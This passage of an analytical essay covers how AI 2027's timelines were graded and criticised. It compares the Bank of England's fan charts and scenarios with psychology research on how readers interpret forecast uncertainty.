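The group also uses *AI 2027* itself to update its forecasts. It writes a detailed path, waits, measures how fast AI development has moved along it, and adjusts the rest of the path to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August the estimate was 70% to 90%.

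If the pace is $p$, an event that the story places at date $T$ moves to

$$T' = 2025.25 + \frac{T - 2025.25}{p},$$

where 2025.25 is the date of publication. Kokotajlo used a pace of 75%. The story's Automated Coder, which the calculation places at the start of 2027, then arrives around the end of July 2027. At 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

This calculation assumes that progress will continue at 75% of the story's pace. At that pace, events in August 2026 were about four months behind schedule. Rescaling extends the delay to seven months for the Automated Coder and eleven months for superintelligence, which the story places at the end of 2027. If a few setbacks caused the delay and progress then returned to the story's pace, as in a random walk, every later event would stay four months late, and the Automated Coder would arrive in early May 2027.

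The results behind the 65% figure offer some support for both treatments. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The measured pace of AI's contribution to research was slow mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the story. That correction is no reason to expect slower growth from now on.

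The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions, which gave between 58% and 66%. They preferred this method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the predictions individually gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

The forecasters dropped some of the oldest predictions from the August grading, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, so part of the improvement since the February grading may come from the change of method. If the two gradings were comparable, they would imply that progress since the start of 2026 had been nearly 90% as fast as in the story.

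Time horizons suggest a larger delay. In the group's original model, a typical path at the story's pace reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's latest figure was 27 hours at a 50% success rate. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would need almost eight more months to reach 120 hours even at a 50% success rate. METR's newer tasks are harder than the ones the forecasters had in mind, so the real delay may be smaller.

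Accounting for what drives AI progress can improve on simply rescaling the story's timeline. At a constant 65% of the story's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and when they included this slowdown in the AI Futures Model, the period shifted to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

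Some of the story's predictions were wrong in ways that changing its timetable cannot fix. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but in February the forecasters estimated that the real lead among American companies was at most two months. The story also has China combining its main AI projects in mid-2026, which apparently has not happened. A longer timetable would only move this event later, but it may never happen, and the story's arms race depends on it.

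### The critics and their alternatives

A blogger who writes as titotal examined the original forecasting model in 2025 and objected to its curves and parameters. Much of the result depended on assuming that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the speed-up used in the OECD's "Accelerates" scenario, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. The forecast then depends mostly on the assumed acceleration, and measurements of the current horizon hardly matter.

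titotal also showed that a curve the group had used to publicise its forecast did not represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The forecasters apologised and agreed to drop one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. The mistake has a large effect on the grading. Measured against the faulty curve, time horizons in 2025 grew at 0.66 times the story's pace, but measured against a typical path from the same model they grew at 1.04 times. The same data could therefore be a reason to delay the forecast or to leave it alone.

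The criticisms had some effect on the group's dates. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The group has since built a new model, but the assumption about how quickly doublings get easier still mattered enough that METR designed a version without it.

The blogger dynomight questioned in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* whether the original forecast needed so much mathematics. Simulation works well for the climate, where scientists understand the rules but cannot work out the consequences in their heads. The first *AI 2027* model mostly extended a single line on a graph, which a person could do by eye. By the same reasoning, finding a flaw in the equations doesn't show that AI progress will slow down.

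As an alternative, dynomight drew 50 curves of plausible futures by hand over METR's data and counted how many reached a given time horizon by each date. The table uses horizons at an 80% success rate.

| Time horizon | Median date | Curves that reach it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Early 2032 | 94% |
| One year | Late 2034 | 88% |
| Ten years | Late 2037 | 54% |

The median dates seem to cover only the curves that reach each threshold. dynomight also gives a 90th percentile of 2045 for the ten-year horizon, which would be impossible across all 50 curves if only 54% of them reach that horizon by 2050. The median across all 50 curves must be later than 2045.

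Hand-drawn curves are complete paths, so they can include a stall followed by a recovery, which a model with fixed parameters may never produce. A forecaster can also update by discarding curves that turned out wrong and seeing where the rest lead. The difficulty is deciding how many steep, straight and flat curves to draw. Those numbers are the forecaster's probabilities, and drawing the curves doesn't justify them. The AI Futures Model partly meets dynomight's objection, because it has separate inputs for compute, labour and software, whose interactions are hard to judge by eye. Many of its parameters still come from intuition.

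Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the difference between a modal story and a median one. A story built from the most likely event at each step can be atypical as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the likelier outcome would leave it out, but it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. If such surprises usually cause delays, the modal story will also move faster than the median future. Lifland accepts that *AI 2027* probably contained too few of them. The team had tried to avoid an unrealistically calm story, but each strange event they added gave critics another improbable detail to attack.

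The forecaster Matthew Barnett would rather have a range of possibilities than one detailed story. The simulations provide such a range for dates and levels of capability, but they don't include the theft of a model, a treaty or a vote to slow down, which determine how *AI 2027* ends. Lifland argued on AXRP that one concrete story lets critics point to the step they reject, and that people find it more compelling than an abstract argument. The group also offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, and David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas to the original, wrote another branch. A collection of such stories would cover more of the political possibilities, but someone would still have to judge how likely each one was.

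## How readers understand fans and scenarios

Readers can draw the wrong conclusions even from a sound forecast. The Bank of England has published fan charts and scenarios for the same quantities, and psychologists have tested similar charts and stories on volunteers. This evidence covers inflation, hurricanes, product demand and politics. No published experiment appears to have tested how people read a fan chart or scenario set about AI, so applying these findings to AI requires judgement.

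### How the Bank of England set its bands

The Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set British interest rates, had to agree on three things for each fan: the mode, the spread around it, and whether the risks were greater above it or below it. The Bank turned these into a distribution by joining halves of two normal curves at the mode. If the standard deviation is $\sigma_d$ below the mode and $\sigma_u$ above it, the chance of an outcome above the mode is $\sigma_u/(\sigma_d+\sigma_u)$, and

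$$\text{mean} - \text{mode} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,(\sigma_u - \sigma_d).$$

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point below it and 1.5 above. Inflation then has a 60% chance of exceeding 2%, and the mean forecast is 2.4%.

According to *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), the Bank based the fan's initial spread on its own forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. Committee members could widen or narrow the fan if the times seemed unusual, but they rarely did. They changed the balance of risks more often, and those changes could carry over from one forecast to the next. The procedure did not specify how a surprise in one quarter should change the forecast for later quarters.

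According to Kate Barker, who served on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee from 2001 to 2010, members widened the fans during the financial crisis but never found a good moment in her time to say that they had become less uncertain. She describes this weakness in their judgements in Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of essays by economists who follow the Bank.

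### Bernanke's reasons for ending the fans

In 2023, the Bank of England commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after most central banks had failed to foresee a surge in inflation. The Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead was 0.64 percentage points from 2015 to 2019 and 4.60 from spring 2021 to autumn 2023. The European Central Bank and Sweden's Riksbank did slightly worse, and Bernanke saw little reason to single out the Bank of England. Still, the figures show the danger of relying on past errors, since a fan based only on those from 2015 to 2019 would have had a 90% band reaching about one percentage point either side of its centre.

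Bernanke thought the committee's adjustments had so little basis in data that they gave a false impression of precision. Members also adjusted each fan separately, although a change in the risks to inflation should affect the risks to growth and unemployment. Making the fans consistent would have required hundreds of simulations, which Bernanke considered impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants interviewed for the review saw little value in the charts, even for teaching people about uncertainty, and the media rarely showed them.

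Bernanke recommended replacing the fans with a record of past errors, a written account of the risks, and selected scenarios. Scenarios could be used to compare interest-rate policies, explore a particular risk, or show what would happen if the committee had misunderstood the economy. The Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 recommendations. It agreed that fans had not been effective at telling the public about risks, but left open whether scenarios were a sufficient substitute.

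Bernanke also criticised the Bank for usually building each forecast by making small changes to the previous one, which bears more directly on the random-walk reading. He warned that this habit could hide a change in how the economy worked, and wanted staff to investigate the causes of large errors. Forecasters who respond to every miss with a small correction are in effect treating the misses as unrelated chance errors.

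Alan Taylor, a current member of the committee, says in his speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that the forecasts made from February 2025 to February 2026 erred persistently in one direction, and that the Bank kept lowering its path for inflation and raising its estimate of spare capacity. He partly blames the assumption that interest rates would follow market prices. That assumption implied very tight policy, so inflation could reach its target in the forecast only if spending recovered strongly, which it never did. A fan chart shows neither the serial correlation in these errors nor their cause.

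### Arguments for keeping the fans

Several essays in Aikman and Barwell's collection defend the fans by criticising scenarios. Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, replied that choosing a few scenarios from the huge number possible is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan. He thought the public had ignored the fans because people want a single number, and would ignore scenarios placed evenly around a central forecast for the same reason. He had considered publishing an even number of scenarios with no central forecast, but expected the outcry to make this politically impossible.

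David Aikman worried about accountability because it is unclear how to grade a choice of scenarios. With a fan, anyone can check over a long period whether inflation has fallen inside the bands as often as the Bank said it would. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* and found the inflation fans relatively accurate and the growth fans less so. A fan can pass this test and still mislead people about the paths a variable might take, because the test is applied to each date separately.

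Richard Barwell objected that interest rates should depend on the mean, which takes account of every outcome and its probability. Scenarios can illustrate the risks around the most likely outcome but don't show where the mean is. Shamik Dhar, an economist at the investment firm BNY Mellon, thought Bernanke had overlooked a way to use both fans and scenarios. His team combines weighted scenarios into a fan, as in the earlier example of slow, moderate and rapid growth in time horizons.

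Barker agreed that the fans as then constructed had probably outlived their usefulness. They mixed different kinds of uncertainty that scenarios could separate, and a very wide fan could make less informed readers think the Bank didn't know what it was doing. But Barker doubted that scenarios would be as good at showing how a known shock might spread through the economy.

*Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Millard, 2026) argues that scenarios suit distinct risks that have a story behind them, while fans suit general uncertainty. A companion paper, *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Millard, 2026), endorses basing fans on past forecast errors and letting forecasters adjust the width using surveys of uncertainty. It finds no convincing way to decide how lopsided a fan should be, which supports Bernanke's complaint about the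 committee's adjustments.

Other central banks have mostly added scenarios without giving up their fans. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, looked at 25 central banks. In 2025 almost three-quarters published fans and about 45% published scenarios, up from about a quarter before the pandemic. The article makes much the same division as Millard, and notes that a single fan hides distinct possible courses, such as those in 2020 with and without a timely Covid-19 vaccine.

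Millard's division between distinct risks and general uncertainty works for some of the uncertainty about AI. A collapse in investment is a distinct risk with a story, while the scatter of benchmark results around a trend is general uncertainty. But a forecaster may also be unsure whether time horizons will double three or four times a year, with no story about why. Millard's rule puts this general uncertainty in a fan, but a fan can't show that the difference in growth rates lasts.

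### Scenarios at the Bank since 2025

In October 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep its fan charts "for now", with bands taken from past errors and no longer adjusted by the committee. The committee would instead describe the balance of risks in words. The paper also distinguished a scenario from a simple change of assumption. Raising energy prices in a model shows how much inflation would rise. A scenario might add that workers come to expect high inflation and demand higher wages, which would explain why inflation lasts.

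In its *Monetary Policy Report* of April 2026, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast because war in the Middle East had made energy prices so uncertain. Taylor recalls a mostly positive reaction rather than the outcry that Goodhart had predicted.

The scenarios varied two drivers, the path of energy prices and the strength of "second-round effects", in which firms and workers respond to higher energy costs by raising other prices and wages. In Scenario A, energy prices fell fairly soon and there were no second-round effects. In Scenario B, energy prices stayed high for longer and the effects were modest. In Scenario C, energy prices rose sharply and stayed high, and the effects were much stronger. Both drivers therefore worsened together from A to C, much as a high population variant combines high fertility with high life expectancy.

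Taylor filled in the missing combinations, for nine paths in all. For a given path of energy prices, inflation was almost the same in the first year whether second-round effects were weak or strong, and diverged only in the second and third years. Someone who saw high inflation in the first year would therefore learn a good deal about energy prices but very little about whether the inflation would last. Wages and firms' pricing decisions would be better early evidence of that. Taylor also defended the published combinations, because a large enough rise in energy prices might itself set off the second-round effects.

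The Bank has since returned to a central forecast and two scenarios. By the time of the November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, inflation was 0.4 percentage points higher than the Bank had projected in July, mainly because motor fuel prices had risen instead of falling. In one scenario, energy prices rise again and wages follow. In the other, households and firms cut their spending, and the rise in energy prices has no second-round effects. The Bank said it would watch pay, pricing behaviour and spare capacity. This gives readers some basis for judging whether the 0.4-point surprise will last, which a fan chart could not have provided.

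Taylor repeats Goodhart's warning that when an odd number of scenarios is published without probabilities, people tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. He suggests giving some guidance on probabilities, and says that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." He puts scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile for energy prices, so the three scenarios were far from equally likely.

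Bank staff have tried to recover that hidden fan. Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, gave each scenario its own distribution, $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_C$, and mixed them:

$$f(x) = w_A f_A(x) + w_B f_B(x) + w_C f_C(x).$$

They then chose the weights $w$, which add up to one, to bring the mixture as close as possible to a reference distribution. For inflation one year ahead, the reference was British firms' expectations. B received nearly two-thirds of the weight, C a third and A almost none. By their measure, the three scenarios covered 99% of the risks that firms saw, compared with 87% to 89% without C.

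This method can answer the objection that nobody can tell how much of the future a small set of scenarios covers, if a trustworthy reference distribution exists. For AI, the pooled forecasts of an expert panel might serve as one. However, the weights are not the probabilities that each scenario will come true. When Brignone and colleagues matched the interest rates implied by the same scenarios to market prices, scenario C's weight rose to two-fifths, and A and B shared the rest. The method also matches the spread at only one date, so it can't show whether the scenarios have the right amount of continuity from year to year.

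### Experiments with fans

In *Anchors aweigh*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested Bernanke's claim that fans communicate poorly. They showed inflation forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including financial journalists and central bank staff. On a scale from 1 to 7 for ease of understanding, the public rated a single line highest, at 4.9, and fans second, at 4.1. Experts rated the line 6.2 and fans 5.8. A design that resembled a car's speedometer scored 3.3 with the public and 3.4 with experts.

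Whatever the format, about 80% of the public and more than 95% of the experts could identify the most likely value. The formats differed more in how much uncertainty people saw. A single line contains no information about uncertainty, and half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell how much there was, while the other half thought there was little. Most people shown a fan chart thought there was a moderate amount.

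A second experiment, with 1,600 people, comes closest to testing how readers respond to a surprise. Participants predicted inflation for several years ahead, saw a central bank forecast as either a single line or a fan, and revised their predictions. They then learned that the forecast had missed, revised again, and finally saw an updated forecast. At first, people who saw the single line moved their predictions slightly further towards the forecast than people who saw the fan. After the miss, people moved their predictions sharply away from the forecast, especially if inflation had moved further from its target, but those who had seen a fan moved theirs considerably less. Fans also gave people a more realistic idea of how uncertain inflation is, particularly if the bands covered 90% of outcomes instead of 70%.

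Earlier laboratory work had been less favourable. Rholes and Petersen (2020) ran simulated economies in which participants' expectations affected inflation. Adding a probability distribution to the central bank's forecast led to larger errors and made participants trust the bank less. The two results are compatible if a single number works best until it proves wrong. In *Building Central Bank Credibility*, McMahon and Rholes (2024) found that people judging a forecaster's accuracy gave too much weight to its latest performance, especially after a bad forecast. A fan may help them put that forecast in proportion.

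For inflation, a calmer reaction to a miss is usually an improvement because the central bank will try to bring inflation back to target, but nobody is steering AI capabilities back to a trend line. If time horizons grow unusually fast for a year because AI has begun to speed up its own development, readers should change their forecast of later growth. If the fan covered that result, they might wrongly conclude that nothing unusual had happened. McMahon and colleagues did not test this possibility. The charts in their first experiment showed random walks, so there was no lasting growth rate to detect. They also did not test scenarios.

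### Separate tracks and animated samples

The cone on American hurricane maps resembles a fan chart. It shows where the centre of a storm is likely to go, and it widens because the forecast becomes less certain. In *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations*, Ruginski and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge the likely damage to an oil platform from several versions of such a map. People who saw a cone tended to think the storm itself would grow. Those who saw a set of possible tracks were less likely to make this mistake.

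*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) found that when a forecast map showed a set of possible hurricane tracks, people expected more damage at a place if one of the tracks crossed it. The tracks were only a sample, so a place between two of them could be in just as much danger. Readers of a scenario set could similarly pay too much attention to the futures it describes and too little to those in between.

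Animation might reduce this problem by showing many samples in turn. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared such animations with error bars and with violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution. People did about equally well with all three on most questions about one quantity, but they compared two or three quantities much more accurately with the animations. This is encouraging, because a reader who wants to know whether a fast first year makes a high fourth year more likely must also consider two quantities together. In an animation of whole paths, the reader could watch whether the paths that start fast stay fast.

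In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, Kale and colleagues (2018) showed participants a noisy series of job figures and asked which of two underlying trends had produced it. Participants also had charts of what each trend would typically look like. They could recognise the right trend from weaker evidence when these charts used animated samples than when they used error bars. However, the researchers told participants what the two possible trends were and did not ask them to forecast later growth.

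### How people judge serial correlation

People don't seem to read a series as a random walk by default. Reimers and Harvey (2011), in *Sensitivity to autocorrelation in judgmental time series forecasting*, asked volunteers to continue series with different degrees of serial correlation. The volunteers noticed the differences but continued independent series as if neighbouring values were related. In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Afrouzi and colleagues found that people forecasting computer-generated series gave too much weight to the latest value. They overreacted most when surprises faded quickly and when forecasting further ahead.

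These results suggest that someone who sees only a list of yearly growth rates may expect a fast year to continue even when it was due to chance. A fan chart could correct this tendency, and perhaps overcorrect it. The volunteers also worked with numbers without any context, whereas AI forecasters know about drivers such as investment and automated research. Nobody knows whether such knowledge makes people better at judging how long a surprise will last.

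### Stories and probabilities

A story provides the causes that a fan leaves out, but causes can make an event seem too likely. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The first event includes every case of the second, so it can't be less likely:

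$$P(\text{invasion and break}) \le P(\text{break}).$$

The analysts nevertheless gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. They wrongly judged the combination more likely because the invasion gave a reason for the break.

Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that wording mattered. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated a well-known version of the problem and found that people made the mistake less often when they could earn a little money for a correct answer, and much less often when they could discuss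 it with others. Some critics also argue that people take "probable" to mean "plausible". That would make the answers less irrational, but it would also mean that authors who call a scenario plausible can't rely on readers to distinguish this from calling it probable.

People who read several scenarios can still overestimate how likely they are. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the futures of countries they knew well, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they gave too much probability to too many of them. If someone considers four rival scenarios one at a time and finds each 40% likely, the probabilities add up to 160%. The effect was strongest among experts with flexible, many-sided views, who were otherwise the better forecasters, because they could more easily imagine how each scenario might come about.

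Scenarios can also distract people from the data. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave volunteers the past demand for a product and asked for forecasts and production decisions. Adding optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could make both the forecasts and the decisions worse. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that reading scenarios raised people's confidence in their forecasts, even when the scenarios conflicted and people gave wider ranges of possible outcomes. The participants apparently felt better informed because they could explain more.

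Fans and stories therefore tend to cause opposite errors. A reader of a fan may dismiss the first sign of a lasting change as chance, while a reader of a story may mistake one possible path for the likely future, as some newspapers did with the year in *AI 2027*. A single experiment could measure both errors for AI. Researchers could show people the earlier fan, which fits both a random walk and a lasting growth rate, and then report a fast first year. They could check whether people's new forecasts for year four were closer to the random walk's or the lasting rate's. Some participants would also get scenarios that explain why growth might stay fast or return to normal. Asking these participants how many of 100 possible futures would follow each scenario would show whether the stories had made one seem too likely.
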